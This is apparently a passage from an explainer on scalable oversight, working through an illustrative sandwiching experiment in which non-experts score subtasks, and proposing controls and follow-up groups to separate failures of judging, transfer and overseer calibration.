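The last row is the whole-task control group, which shows how much the model could have learned from good feedback on complete documents. In this example, subtask training with non-experts achieves 40% of that improvement:

(42 − 30) ÷ (60 − 30) = 0.40

The group whose subtasks experts scored helps explain the missing 18 points. Better judges would recover 6 of them, and the other 12 are lost by practising subtasks instead of the whole. Without that group, researchers might blame the non-experts for a failure of transfer. Decomposition would still be worth using here because it did better than having non-experts score complete documents.

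Each copy needs a comparable amount of training, and giving every copy 1,000 attempts wouldn't achieve that, because a complete document is much longer than one subtask. Researchers could match the total training computation, then repeat the experiment with supervisors' hours matched instead, since an overseer may be short of either. They should also train several copies in each group so that one unusual run doesn't decide the result.

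Each of the three approaches could then be tested in an additional group. One copy might practise the subtasks along with joined problems that a program can check, another might learn the subtasks in an altered format, and a third might practise the subtasks along with short, simple documents that non-experts can judge. If one approach closed most of the 12-point gap, developers would have a reason to try it where there are no experts.

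Having the non-experts predict the final score from the subtask results alone would also be useful. If they expected 75 and the experts gave 42, an overseer in their position would have trusted the model far too much. This would be a failure of judgement as well as of transfer. It could do more harm than a failure of transfer alone, because an overseer who knows that the model is bad at the whole task can decide not to use it.

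Sandwiching can't directly test tasks that are beyond every expert. Researchers could repeat the experiment with longer and more interdependent documents and see how the 40% changes. If it fell to 20%, they would have good reason to expect worse results on tasks that no expert can do. If it stayed at 40%, expecting the same on those tasks would still rely on easy-to-hard generalisation, this time by the oversight method as well as the model.
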